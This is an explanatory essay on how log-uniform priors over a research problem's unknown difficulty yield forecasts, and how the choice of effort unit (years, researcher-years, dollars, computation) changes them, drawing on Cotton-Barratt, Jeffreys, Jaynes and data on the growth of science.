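# How the choice of effort unit changes forecasts from log-uniform difficulty priors

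## What does it mean to be log-uniform about a problem's difficulty?

A log-uniform difficulty prior is a probability distribution over the effort needed to solve a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve. It gives equal probability to ranges of effort whose endpoints have the same ratio, so the problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. Forecasters use it when they cannot estimate the required effort even to within a factor of ten. They combine it with a record of past effort and a guess about future effort to estimate the chance of a solution by a given date. That estimate can depend heavily on whether they measure effort in years, researchers, dollars or computation.

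Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the model in 2014 while asking how to prioritise work on problems when the chances of success are unclear. Two of his examples were building an economically efficient fusion reactor and proving the Goldbach conjecture, which dates from 1742 and claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician in 2014 could not have ruled out that one clever person would settle the conjecture within a year, or that it would take many people another century. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but a planner can make a fairly good estimate by counting the children and pricing the laptops.

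The model is for one-off problems. Research questions are the central case, though Cotton-Barratt also includes efforts such as lobbying for a political change. The model doesn't cover repetitive work. An editor who has proofread many pages can predict quite well how long a 100,000-word book will take, because the slow and quick pages average out. Splitting a research problem into sub-questions doesn't make the total effort similarly predictable, since one sub-question may account for nearly all of the difficulty.

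### The threshold and the flat prior

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, which nobody knows in advance. The problem is completely solved once people have put in D units of effort, and not solved at all before then. The forecaster must also be able to recognise success, because otherwise a lack of success would carry no information.

He acknowledges that this is a simplification, since units of effort differ in quality and researchers get lucky or unlucky. He believed that allowing for this would not change the expectations much, but he left the check for later work. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) instead models difficulty as setting the rate at which work on a sound approach produces a breakthrough, rather than as a threshold. That rate may be zero for a hard problem.

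One argument for a prior over D that is flat on a logarithmic scale starts from total ignorance. A person with no information about the scale of a problem should hold a prior that favours no scale, which leads to a power law and, after some failure, to a Pareto distribution, a close relative of the log-uniform. Cotton-Barratt treats that as an idealised case and bases his own proposal on the weaker assumption that the forecaster is unsure of D's order of magnitude. Roughly, this means that for any X, the forecaster gives no more than a 30% chance (the figure is adjustable) to D lying between X and 10X. The forecaster's probability density on the log scale will then be fairly smooth, probably with a single peak, which cannot be narrow. Such a curve is nowhere very far from flat, so a flat line approximates it tolerably well over a limited range.

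The other reason is convenience. Few people could write down their true distribution, and a flat one is quick to use.

The approximation is, in his words, "never exactly true", and it cannot hold everywhere, because a flat line that runs forever in both directions has infinite area beneath it, whereas probabilities must add up to 1. He proposes estimating the plausible range of D and spreading the probability evenly across it, which turns the curve into a box. In the example he drew, the box was never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. That is only one illustrative curve, and its fit in the central range is little guide to the edges, where the box drops straight to zero but a real belief would tail off.

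He also describes cases where the flat shape is wrong. If a project has a mysterious part and a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units, its difficulty can't be below 1,000 and may well cluster just above it. If a slow but sure method takes 100,000 units, and we don't know whether a faster one exists, the distribution should have a spike near 100,000.

An assumption similar to the flat prior can be applied to whole fields. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt considered a field with many separate problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to their benefits. Each doubling of the total effort then brings roughly the same benefit, though this pattern weakens as the field nears its last problems. In one simulation with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before and all worked on in parallel, the return on an extra unit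 of effort fell by a factor of about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Strictly logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9. The argument assumes an even spread of difficulties, so it is not evidence that real difficulties are spread that way, but a forecaster can check whether a field's record shows roughly equal benefits from each doubling of effort.

### From the prior to a forecast

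Let a be the floor, the smallest difficulty to which the prior gives any probability, and let b be the ceiling, the largest. Equal lengths of the log scale hold equal probability. So the chance that D is at most x is the share of the logarithmic distance from a to b that lies below x:

P(D ≤ x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a), for x between a and b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the forecast before any work begins.

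Now suppose that people have spent a total of x₀ without success. The failure shows that D is greater than x₀. The forecaster cuts away the part of the box below x₀ and scales up the rest until it again sums to 1. The chance of success by the time the total reaches x₁ is the probability between x₀ and x₁ divided by all the probability above x₀:

P(D ≤ x₁ | D > x₀) = [ln(x₁/a) − ln(x₀/a)] / [ln(b/a) − ln(x₀/a)] = ln(x₁/x₀) / ln(b/x₀).

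The floor has dropped out, and the ceiling has not. Most of what follows from a log-uniform prior comes from this one line.

If people have spent 10,000 researcher-years on a problem without solving it, and the ceiling is 10 million, the chance that the next doubling of total effort solves it is ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%. This chance doesn't depend on the floor, so two people who disagree about how easy the problem might once have been can still agree on the forecast. With a floor of 1 researcher-year, the prior spans seven orders of magnitude, and the original probability that D lay between 10,000 and 20,000 was 4.3%. Four of those seven orders of magnitude have passed without success, so only three-sevenths of the probability remains, and 4.3% divided by three-sevenths is 10%. With a floor of 100, the original probability was 6.0%, three-fifths remains, and the answer is again 10%.

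They cannot disagree about the ceiling so cheaply. It helps to speak of the headroom, the number of orders of magnitude between the total so far and the ceiling. The chance of success is then the number of orders of magnitude about to be covered, divided by the headroom. A doubling covers 0.30 of an order of magnitude. With 10,000 researcher-years already spent, the results are these:

| Ceiling (researcher-years) | Headroom | Chance over the next doubling | Chance over the next tenfold increase |
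|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 1 million | 2 | 15% | 50% |
| 10 million | 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 billion | 5 | 6% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 4% | 13% |

The upper limit b is a judgement about the most effort the problem could plausibly need, and the record of past effort doesn't determine it. Moving b from a million to a billion cuts the forecast by more than half. Cotton-Barratt thinks people can estimate the width of the range more easily than the abstract parameter that a Pareto distribution requires. That may be right, but an easier estimate may still not be accurate enough when the forecast is this sensitive to it.

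We can't avoid choosing a finite ceiling b. As b grows without limit, so does ln(b/x₀), while ln(x₁/x₀) stays fixed, so the chance of success shrinks to zero for every finite x₁. In the limit, even multiplying the effort by a billion has no chance of success, because the flat prior puts all of its weight beyond any finite amount of effort. The chance falls slowly, though. A ceiling a hundred orders of magnitude above the present total still leaves 0.3% for the next doubling.

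In this model, each failed doubling of effort raises the chance that the next one will succeed. If the total reaches 20,000 researcher-years and the problem is still open, the chance of solving it during the next doubling is ln 2 / ln 500, or about 11%. If that doubling also fails, the chance for the following one is nearly 13%. The chance rises because the forecaster assumes that the answer lies below the ceiling, so each failure concentrates all the probability in a smaller remaining range. Near the ceiling the result becomes absurd, with success guaranteed during the final doubling. A forecaster who would not believe that guarantee has set the ceiling too low or has not allowed for the possibility that the problem may have no solution.

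For a single extra unit of effort, the chance of success is approximately

1 / [x₀ × ln(b/x₀)].

In the worked case, one more researcher-year has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of solving the problem. At a total of 100,000 researcher-years, the chance is 1 in 460,000. The chance per doubling rises while the chance per researcher-year falls, because each doubling takes twice as many researcher-years as the last. (The chance per researcher-year starts to rise once the total passes about 37% of the ceiling, another effect of the prior's abrupt cutoff there.) Cotton-Barratt describes the chance after failure as "slightly higher" than the one computed before work began. That is true early on, but in the worked case, with a floor of 1, it is more than twice as high.

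The formula should not be relied on for very small steps. It gives the next hundred dollars spent on fusion some chance of finishing the work, yet anyone who looks at the state of the field can see that it won't. Cotton-Barratt concedes this, but replies that the stretch just ahead, where observers can see that success is unlikely, matters much less than it first appears for deciding whether to fund more work. The objection is weaker for a forecast over a whole doubling, but it still applies. If experts can see that a problem is nowhere near solved, some of the 10% should move to higher levels of effort.

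A firm single guess at D would give very different answers. Someone sure that D is 15,000 would expect the doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 to succeed, and someone sure that it is 25,000 would expect it to fail. The forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) uses the same box to warn against relying on a single guess. The wider the uncertainty on the log scale, the smaller the chance that a particular increase in effort solves the problem, and for a box that chance is inversely proportional to the width.

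### When the problem may have no solution

Some problems may be unsolvable with any finite effort, a possibility we have ignored so far. Fusion power might never become economical, and a mathematical conjecture can turn out to be undecidable from the accepted axioms. To account for this, we set aside a probability q that the problem is unsolvable and spread only the remaining 1 − q across the box.

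If q describes the forecaster's belief today, with the record of failure already taken into account, the correction is a single multiplication:

chance of success by x₁ = (1 − q) × ln(x₁/x₀) / ln(b/x₀).

With q at 20%, the 10% in the worked case becomes 8%.

The calculation is harder if the 20% is a belief from before the work started. A solvable problem had a fair chance of being solved in the first 10,000 researcher-years, so the failure to solve it makes it more likely that the problem is unsolvable. The size of this update depends on how much of the log-uniform distribution lay below 10,000, which depends on the floor. With a floor of 1, the probability that the problem is unsolvable rises from 20% to 37%, and the chance of solving it during the next doubling of total effort is 6.3%. With a floor of 100, the probability that it is unsolvable rises only to 29%, and the chance of solving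 it is 7.1%. The floor therefore cancels out only if the forecaster assumes the problem is solvable or judges its solvability afresh on present evidence.

This also fixes the forecast near the ceiling, b. As total effort approaches b without success, the forecaster becomes steadily surer that the problem has no solution, instead of expecting success just before b.

### What counts as effort

The formulas work with any measure of effort that can be added up, and the forecaster chooses which one to use. Four are common. Calendar years measure the time since work began, regardless of how many people were working. A researcher-year is one person working full-time on the problem for a year. Dollars measure spending, preferably adjusted for inflation. Computing operations are the elementary arithmetic steps that machines carry out for the work.

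In every case, x₀ and x₁ are cumulative totals of all the effort from the beginning up to some date. When people say that a field is large or well funded, they usually mean its effort per year. A field with 1,000 researchers, for example, adds 1,000 researcher-years to its total each year. The log-uniform formula uses only the totals. The forecaster uses effort per year afterwards, to work out when the total will reach x₁.

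In the worked example, the next doubling requires another 10,000 researcher-years. A field therefore has a 10% chance of success over the next century if it stays at 100 researchers, or over the next decade if it stays at 1,000. If effort is measured in calendar years instead, the number of researchers doesn't affect how long a doubling takes, because the total grows by one each year regardless.

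Converting researcher-years to researcher-hours changes none of this, because the ratios x₁/x₀ and b/x₀ stay the same, but switching to a different measure can change a great deal. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, is an example. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic released a proof in November 2026 that he had developed with the company's model Claude, and two organisations that maintain proof-checking software certified it as correct the next day. The problem's difficulty was therefore 167 calendar years, but nobody recorded how many researcher-years it took. A forecaster in 1959 would have counted 100 calendar years, about 60% of the eventual total, but hardly any computing operations, because electronic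 computers had existed for less than two decades.

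## Which changes of unit leave a log-uniform prior unchanged?

Converting researcher-years to researcher-hours multiplies every amount of effort in the forecast by the same number, 2,000 if a working year has 2,000 hours. The forecast depends only on the ratios between these amounts, so it stays the same.

The proof takes one line. Let X be an amount of effort in the old measure and Y = cX the same effort in the new one, where c is a positive constant. Then

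ln(cx₁/cx₀) / ln(cb/cx₀) = ln(x₁/x₀) / ln(b/x₀).

On a logarithmic scale, multiplying by c adds ln c to every point, so the uniform density shifts without changing its width or height.

Converting to dollars also leaves the prior log-uniform if every researcher-year costs the same. At a constant $100,000, the 10,000 researcher-years already spent in the worked case become $1 billion, the ceiling becomes $1 trillion, and the next doubling still has a 10% chance of success. If wages rise faster than inflation, no single c converts the whole total, because a researcher-year cost less in the early years than it does now. Whether the prior stays log-uniform then depends on how the number of researchers changes as wages rise.

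### Powers

A cube's volume is the third power of its side, and some pairs of effort measures have a similar relation. Suppose that Y = cXᵏ, with k positive. Taking logarithms gives

ln Y = ln c + k ln X.

The constant slides the box and the power stretches it, but a stretched flat box is still flat. So if the difficulty is log-uniform between a and b in the old measure, it is log-uniform between caᵏ and cbᵏ in the new one. The forecast becomes

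ln(cx₁ᵏ/cx₀ᵏ) / ln(cbᵏ/cx₀ᵏ) = k ln(x₁/x₀) / [k ln(b/x₀)] = ln(x₁/x₀) / ln(b/x₀).

The two k's cancel only because the forecaster has converted the ceiling as well as the totals to the new unit. A forecast made before any work begins also requires converting the floor.

No other increasing change of unit keeps the prior flat on the log scale. To see why, suppose that Y rises whenever X does, and that the difficulty is log-uniform in both measures, between a and b in the first and between a′ and b′ in the second. Pick any amount of effort x, and let y be the same effort in the new measure. The difficulty lies below x in one measure exactly when it lies below y in the other, so the two probabilities must be equal:

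ln(x/a) / ln(b/a) = ln(y/a′) / ln(b′/a′).

Solving for ln y gives

ln y = ln a′ + k ln(x/a), where k = ln(b′/a′) / ln(b/a).

That is a straight line in ln x, and taking exponentials gives y = cxᵏ, with c = a′/aᵏ. A forecaster can check any two measures by plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes. If the plot is a straight line, a log-uniform prior in one measure is also log-uniform in the other. If it curves, the prior can be log-uniform in at most one of them.

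### Totals that grow

The plot is straight when both totals grow exponentially, even at different rates. Let t be the number of years from now, and let the totals be X = x₀e^(gt) and Y = y₀e^(ht). Solving the first equation for t and substituting into the second gives

Y = y₀(X/x₀)^(h/g),

which is a power relation with k = h/g.

A rising wage fits this pattern if the field is growing too. Suppose total researcher-years grow by 4% a year and the wage by 2%. Total dollars then grow by about 6% a year, so k is 1.5. The prior is still log-uniform in dollars, but three orders of magnitude of headroom in researcher-years become 4.5 in dollars.

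A forecaster who converts the ceiling gets a 10% chance of success for the next doubling of researcher-years, whichever measure they use. A forecaster who instead assumes that the problem needs at most three more orders of magnitude of effort, and applies that limit to dollars, gets 15% for the same period. This lowers the ceiling from 10 million researcher-years to 1 million, so the second forecaster has become more optimistic about the problem, probably without noticing. Reusing the same headroom multiplies the chance of success over any given period by k, until the chance reaches 100%.

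This mistake is easy to make because people hold such ceilings vaguely, and a round number of orders of magnitude sounds equally reasonable in any measure. Cotton-Barratt's 30% limit on the probability within any factor of ten has a similar weakness, since whether a prior meets it can depend on the measure. A log-uniform prior four orders of magnitude wide puts 25% in each order of magnitude, which meets the limit. In a measure where k is one-half, the same prior is only two orders of magnitude wide and puts 50% in each, which exceeds it.

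The ratio h/g is a forecast about two growth rates, unlike the 3 in a cube's volume, which comes from geometry. The forecast has to hold from the present total to the ceiling. Past growth matters only through the present totals, since everything below x₀ has been excluded. If wages level off halfway to the ceiling, the plot bends at that point, and a prior that is flat in one measure is no longer flat in the other.

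With calendar time and an exponentially growing total, the plot is curved from the start. Suppose that work on an unsolved problem began 50 years ago, that total effort doubles every decade, and that the ceiling is five doublings away. A prior that is log-uniform in effort gives each doubling the same probability, so each of the next five decades gets 20%. A prior that is log-uniform in years since the start, with its ceiling on the same date, gives 26% to the first of those decades and 15% to the last. Moving the ceiling can't reconcile the two, because the second prior would still give earlier decades more probability than later ones.

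Calendar years do no harm when effort grows as a power of the time elapsed, which includes a field of constant size.

| Old measure | New measure | Relation | Still log-uniform? | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years | Researcher-hours | Y = 2,000X | Yes | Same |
| Researcher-years, total growing 4% a year | Dollars, total growing 6% a year | Y = cX^1.5 | Yes | 1.5 times as large |
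| Calendar years | Researcher-years, constant staff | Y = cX | Yes | Same |
| Calendar years | Researcher-years, staff rising from zero by the same number each year | Y = cX² | Yes | Twice as large |
| Calendar years | Researcher-years, total growing exponentially | Not a power | No | No equivalent |

The last row also covers a constant staff whose wages rise steadily. Researcher-years then grow linearly while dollars grow roughly exponentially, so a log-uniform prior over one isn't log-uniform over the other.

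### The cube factory

A version of this problem arises in philosophy with the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities should give them equal probability. The rule is easy to apply to the six faces of a die, but for a continuous quantity, the probabilities it gives depend on how one describes the quantity.

In *The Cube Factory Paradox*, Reiff (2025) quotes a standard example from Bas van Fraassen's 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*, in which a factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. As Schwarz explains in *Simplicity and indifference*, the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over lengths from 0 to 2 cm, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres. Schwarz thinks the hard part of the principle of indifference is explaining which possibilities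 count as similar enough to deserve equal probability.

A log-uniform prior can't be used on van Fraassen's range because the range starts at zero, which is infinitely far down a logarithmic scale. If the sides instead run from 1 to 3 cm, a uniform prior over length gives a 1/2 chance that a side is under 2 cm. A uniform prior over volume, which runs from 1 to 27 cubic centimetres, gives 7/26, or 27%. A log-uniform prior gives 63% whether it is over length (ln 2 / ln 3), face area (ln 4 / ln 9) or volume (ln 8 / ln 27).

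The agreement depends on converting the limits. Someone who kept the numbers 1 and 3 when switching from side length to volume would be certain that no side exceeds 1.44 cm, the cube root of 3, even though sides can be up to 3 cm long. Reusing the same headroom after a change of unit is the same mistake.

The log-uniform prior does not give the same answer for every description of a cube. Suppose the factory charges $10 per order plus $1 per cubic centimetre, so that prices run from $11 to $37 and a cube with a 2 cm side costs $18. A log-uniform prior over price gives a 41% chance that the side is under 2 cm. The answer changes because the fixed $10 charge keeps price and side length from being related by a power law. The same thing happens when two forecasters count calendar years from different starting dates, because their counts differ by a constant.

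### Jeffreys's argument from powers

Log-uniform priors were in use long before anyone applied them to research problems. In *Theory of Probability*, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys (1939) wanted a formal way to express ignorance of a quantity as a starting point for statistical reasoning. He pointed out that a uniform prior can't do this for a positive quantity with no upper limit, because it puts finite weight below any given number and infinite weight above it. This implies that the quantity is certainly larger than any number we choose.

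He also objected that a person who knows nothing about a quantity v knows nothing about its powers either. Physicists can describe a substance by its density or by the reciprocal, the volume per unit of mass. Some experiments measured the charge on the electron and others measured the square of the charge. A prior that is uniform for a quantity is not uniform for its reciprocal or its square.

Jeffreys proposed giving a small interval dv a probability proportional to dv/v. This is the log-uniform prior, because dv/v is the length of the interval on a logarithmic scale. For any power n,

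d(vⁿ)/vⁿ = n dv/v,

and the constant n disappears once the probabilities have to add up to 1. He also treated the case where v lies between two limits, and raised both limits to the power n along with v, just as a forecaster must convert the floor and ceiling.

His claim that dv/v is "the only rule that is invariant for powers" needs a qualification, because for v above 1, a prior proportional to dv/(v ln v) also keeps its form when we raise v to a power. However, this prior changes with the unit in which we measure v, because ln v does. We get it by taking a prior that is log-uniform over calendar years and translating it into a total that starts at 1 and grows exponentially. So to rule out the calendar-year prior, we have to require that a prior keep its form under changes of unit as well as powers.

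Jeffreys did insist on this, in a separate argument based on physical dimensions. If v is a length, its prior can't contain the sine of v, because the sine of a length is meaningless. It also can't contain v divided by some fixed length a, because that would set the odds that v is larger than a, and a person who knows those odds knows something about v. That leaves only a power of v, and every power except −1 implies that v is certainly above, or certainly below, any finite value.

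By this standard, a forecaster with a floor and a ceiling is not ignorant, because both are fixed amounts of effort. Jeffreys accepted such limits in practice. An experimenter's choice of instrument already implies rough bounds on the measurement error, and cutting off the prior at those bounds makes a negligible difference if the observed error falls well inside them. This argument doesn't carry over to research problems. The experimenter has data that constrain the error from above and below, whereas the forecaster knows only that the difficulty exceeds x₀, so it could still lie anywhere between x₀ and the ceiling.

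### Jaynes's argument from scale

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), kept Jeffreys's rule but gave a different reason for it. No prior can keep its form under every change of variable, so he asked which quantities the rule suits. The rule doesn't suit every positive quantity. Suppose that μ can be any real number, that our ignorance of it calls for a uniform prior, and that μ = θ − 1/θ with θ positive. The matching prior for θ is then proportional to (1 + 1/θ²)dθ, not to dθ/θ as Jeffreys's rule would give.

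Jaynes started from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He imagined two observers who time the same random process with watches that run at different speeds. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they have the same information, so both must use the same formula for their prior.

The argument works for effort too. One forecaster counts researcher-years and writes the prior density as f(x). Another counts in a unit that makes every number c times as large. If they are equally ignorant, the second uses the same function f, and both must give the same probability to the same small range of effort:

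f(x) dx = f(cx) c dx.

This must hold for every c. Setting x = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so the density is inversely proportional to effort, which makes the prior log-uniform.

Jaynes admitted that nobody is ignorant of scale over an unlimited range. No earthly problem stays equivalent when it is rescaled from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy. He held that the argument still fixes the shape of the prior within the range where we are ignorant. It doesn't determine where that range ends, so the ceiling remains a separate judgement.

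Jaynes's method also covers ignorance of location, where shifting a quantity by a constant leaves our knowledge unchanged and the prior is uniform. If total effort grows exponentially at rate g, multiplying the required effort by c delays the solution by (ln c)/g years. So someone ignorant of the scale of effort is ignorant of the location of the solution date, and should spread probability evenly over dates. Someone ignorant of the scale of the waiting time should use a log-uniform prior over years since work began. Both apply Jaynes's method correctly but get different forecasts.

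### Is the choice of invariance itself a judgement?

It seems to be, since the two forecasters disagree about which changes would leave them equally ignorant. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, took up this objection through a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. The problem is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether we spread the probability evenly over the chord's distance from the centre, the angles at which it meets the circle, or the position of its midpoint. Henri Poincaré had tried requiring that the answer stay the same when the lines move or rotate. Jaynes conceded that this requirement looks like another intuition, no better founded than the three it was meant to judge between.

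Jaynes replied by applying indifference to whole problems instead of events. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or position, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on either. Only 1/2 meets that condition. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction.

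The reply works well for straws but is less helpful to a forecaster, who can't repeat the same research problem 128 times. It also assumes that the question has a definite answer, and Jaynes doubted that every such question does. His example was a mixture of water and wine that is known to be at least half wine. The chance that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if we are indifferent over the fraction of wine, and 1/3 if we are indifferent over the ratio of water to wine. He suggested that the problem leaves too much unspecified for any answer to be indifferent to all of it.

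A problem of unknown difficulty is more like the wine example than the straws example, because its description leaves open both the unit and the kind of effort that matters. Indifference to the unit gives a log-uniform prior. But by the uniqueness proof, no prior can be log-uniform in both calendar years and an exponentially growing total of effort. The forecaster also has to specify what brings a solution closer, such as the passage of time or the work people put in.

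One could instead treat the prior as a convention. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) reports that Jeffreys himself moved toward this view and away from the idea that ignorance has a unique representation. A shared convention is useful in a laboratory, where enough data will usually outweigh the prior. But when the only evidence is a record of failure, much of the answer depends on which convention was chosen.

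The course notes *Choosing priors* recommend writing down what one knows instead of searching for a prior that represents ignorance. To guess the length of an unfamiliar bacterium, their author starts from absurdly small and absurdly large sizes and moves inwards, stopping where he would no longer bet a year's salary against the value. That gives 100 nanometres and 1 millimetre, and he fits a bell curve to this range on a logarithmic scale. The bell curve avoids the abrupt cutoffs of a log-uniform prior, and a forecaster could set a ceiling in a similar way. But the forecaster must still choose a measure of effort. If one measure is a power of another, converting between them stretches a bell curve on the log scale just as it stretches a uniform distribution. Converting from calendar years to an exponentially growing total distorts the shape of both.

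## Why do the last few years make up most of an exponentially growing total?

A calendar counts every year equally, but in an exponentially growing total the recent years contain most of the effort. Suppose the total is C now and has grown by a fraction r every year. T years ago it was C(1+r)^−T, and people have added the rest since. Dividing by C gives the share of the total that falls in the last T years:

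share = 1 − (1+r)^−T.

The last column of the table below compares the total effort with the latest year's effort. The latest year supplied r/(1+r) of the total, so the total equals (1+r)/r years of work at that year's pace.

| Growth of the total | Doubling time | Share from the last ten years | Total, in years of present effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 35 years | 18% | 51 |
| 5% a year | 14 years | 39% | 21 |
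| 10% a year | 7.3 years | 61% | 11 |
| 50% a year | 1.7 years | 98% | 3 |
| Calendar time, fifty years after the start | – | 20% | 50 |

If T is the doubling time, the last T years contain half of all the effort ever made, and the next T years will contain as much as all the years before them. In an old legend, the inventor of chess asks a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The last square needs one grain more than the other 63 combined.

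### Price's claim about living scientists

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made this arithmetic famous. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), as quoted by Today in Science History, he estimated that "80 to 90 percent of all the scientists that have ever lived" were alive at the time. He had noticed that the number of scientists was doubling roughly every 15 years. If people live for 45 years after becoming scientists, the number doubles three times in that period, so seven-eighths of all scientists who have ever lived are still alive. The same growth rate and lifespan give the same share at any date.

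In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend later checked the claim against doctorates awarded in the United States, Britain, Australia, India and China. He assumed that people earn a doctorate at 27 and die at 80, so everyone who earned one between 1959 and 2012 was still alive. These people made up 90% of his total. The check is rough because his data for most countries other than the United States began only in 1999, and he extended them backwards in a straight line to each country's first doctorates. He also found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 18 years since 1961. With that doubling time, the formula gives 87% for a span of 53 years, which is still close to 90%.

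Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, still give Price's range, but that range describes the last half-century, not the last few years, and includes people who have stopped doing research. Knödlseder (2026), in *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community*, identified about 298,000 people who had published in astronomy since 1800 and estimated that roughly 100,000 of them, about a third, were still active in 2025. Many others must be alive but have left the field, since half of those who published that year had been publishing for seven years or less.

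### How fast do real measures grow?

Price's 15-year doubling time corresponds to growth of 4.7% a year. More recent growth rates are mostly of similar size, but they depend on what one counts.

*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) measured a cumulative total directly by combining publication counts from four databases. The total grew by 4.1% a year from the seventeenth century to 2018, and by 5.1% a year after 1952. *Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) compared yearly figures for 2000 to 2021. Publications and universities' research spending both roughly tripled, while the number of university researchers doubled.

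Bonaglia, Rivera León and colleagues (2025), at the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization, estimate in *End of Year Edition* that world spending on research of all kinds, including research by companies, nearly tripled in real terms between 2000 and 2024. Where a country had not reported recent spending, they assumed that its last known share of GDP still held, so the latest figures are partly guesswork.

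| What is growing | Period | Growth a year | Share from the last ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All publications to date | 1952–2018 | 5.1% | 39% | Bornmann and colleagues |
| University research spending | 2000–2021 | 5.4% | 41% | Tijssen and colleagues |
| University researchers | 2000–2021 | 3.4% | 28% | Tijssen and colleagues |
| World research spending | 2000–2024 | 4.7% | 37% | Bonaglia and colleagues |
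| Authors in the earth sciences | 1975–2025 | 6.7% | 48% | Knödlseder |
| Authors in astronomy | 1975–2025 | 4.3% | 34% | Knödlseder |
| Papers in astronomy | 1975–2025 | 2.0% | 18% | Knödlseder |

The growth rates for spending and university researchers are calculated from the tripling and doubling. The shares are calculated as if each rate had always held. If growth was once faster, the early total was smaller than the formula implies, and the recent share is larger. Growth was once faster in astronomy, for example, where the number of authors grew sixfold and the number of papers fivefold between 1950 and 1970.

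Measures of effort can also grow at very different rates within one field, such as astronomy. Besides the rates for authors and papers, Knödlseder cites growth of 1% a year for ground-based facilities and 3.2% for space facilities over the last 30 years. Someone who thinks discoveries come from telescopes would therefore place much less of the field's total effort in recent years than someone who thinks they come from astronomers.

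Publications are an output of research, so they track effort only if papers per researcher stay constant. Tijssen and colleagues found that papers per university researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3 a year between 2000 and 2021. In astronomy, the number of papers divided by the number of authors has fallen from over 2 in the nineteenth century to 0.3. The two ratios have different denominators (full-time-equivalent university staff and everyone who signed a paper), but neither has stayed constant.

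Growth has slowed for some measures. The OECD (2026) estimates that real research spending across its mostly rich member countries rose by only 2.6% in both 2023 and 2024. Growth in the research workforce has not slowed in the same way over the past decade. Researchers rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of employment in the average member country between 2015 and 2024, according to a separate OECD (2026) release. Allowing for rounding, their share grew by between 2.4% and 4.9% a year, and any growth in total employment would add to that.

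All these rates are far below the 50% in the first table, but computation can grow much faster than a workforce. If the computation used to train AI systems quadrupled every year, three-quarters of the total would come from the last twelve months, and only about one-millionth would be more than ten years old.

### Do the early years still count?

Under a log-uniform prior, the earlier years of a steadily growing field still matter to a forecast, even though the last few contain most of the effort. A year of growth at rate r multiplies the total effort C by 1+r, which moves it a distance of ln(1+r) on the log scale, however large C is. Over a century of growth at 10% a year, the last decade contains 61% of the effort but only a tenth of the logarithmic distance. If the prior's range includes the whole century, every decade has the same prior chance of success.

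This affects how much we can learn from a long record of failure. Suppose people have worked on a problem for a century without solving it, and somebody concludes that it is unlikely to be solved soon. Someone else could reply that most of the work is recent, so the early decades, when only a handful of people were trying, hardly count. Whether this is a good reply depends on what determines the work's chance of success.

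Suppose that every researcher-year is equally likely to solve the problem, and that the last decade's work had a 50% chance of solving it. The previous ninety years contained only 39% of the century's effort, so the work done then had about a 35% chance. Its failure is unsurprising and gives little reason to revise the 50%.

If instead every doubling of the total is equally likely to solve the problem, each of the nine earlier decades also had a 50% chance of solving it. The probability that all nine would fail is 1 in 512. Anyone who thought that a decade's growth had a 50% chance should now think the chance is much lower, even though few people were working in the early decades.

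Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy forecasts when AI will match people at virtually any cognitive task. It mentions a year of one researcher's work as a possible unit of trial and error, but its calculations use percentage increases in total researcher-years. The early years of AI research, when little work was done, therefore count according to how much they multiplied the total.

The log-uniform prior is closer to an equal chance of success per doubling of effort, so early failures noticeably raise any probability the forecaster gives to the problem having no solution. Suppose that a century ago a forecaster gave that possibility a 20% probability and spread the other 80% log-uniformly over the total effort of the next two centuries, with effort growing 10% a year. Ninety years of failure would have raised the 20% to 31%, and the last decade would have raised it only to 33%.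 If the forecaster had spread the 80% evenly over units of effort, up to the same ceiling, the 20% would hardly have moved, because the total so far is less than a ten-thousandth of that ceiling.

Someone who uses the log scale because they don't know the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty can't also use the small amount of work done in the early decades as a reason to dismiss them.

### Poor records and young fields

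Old records are usually the least accurate, but errors in them barely change a growing total. At 5% growth a year, work done more than fifty years ago makes up 9% of the total. If the field did twice as much work in that period as the records show, and the ceiling is three orders of magnitude away, correcting the records raises the chance of success over the next doubling from 10.0% to 10.2%.

The publication counts are an even clearer case. Bornmann and colleagues had to estimate many of the values before 1900 because some databases don't reach back that far. But by their growth rates, everything published before 1900 makes up only about half a percent of the total in 2018.

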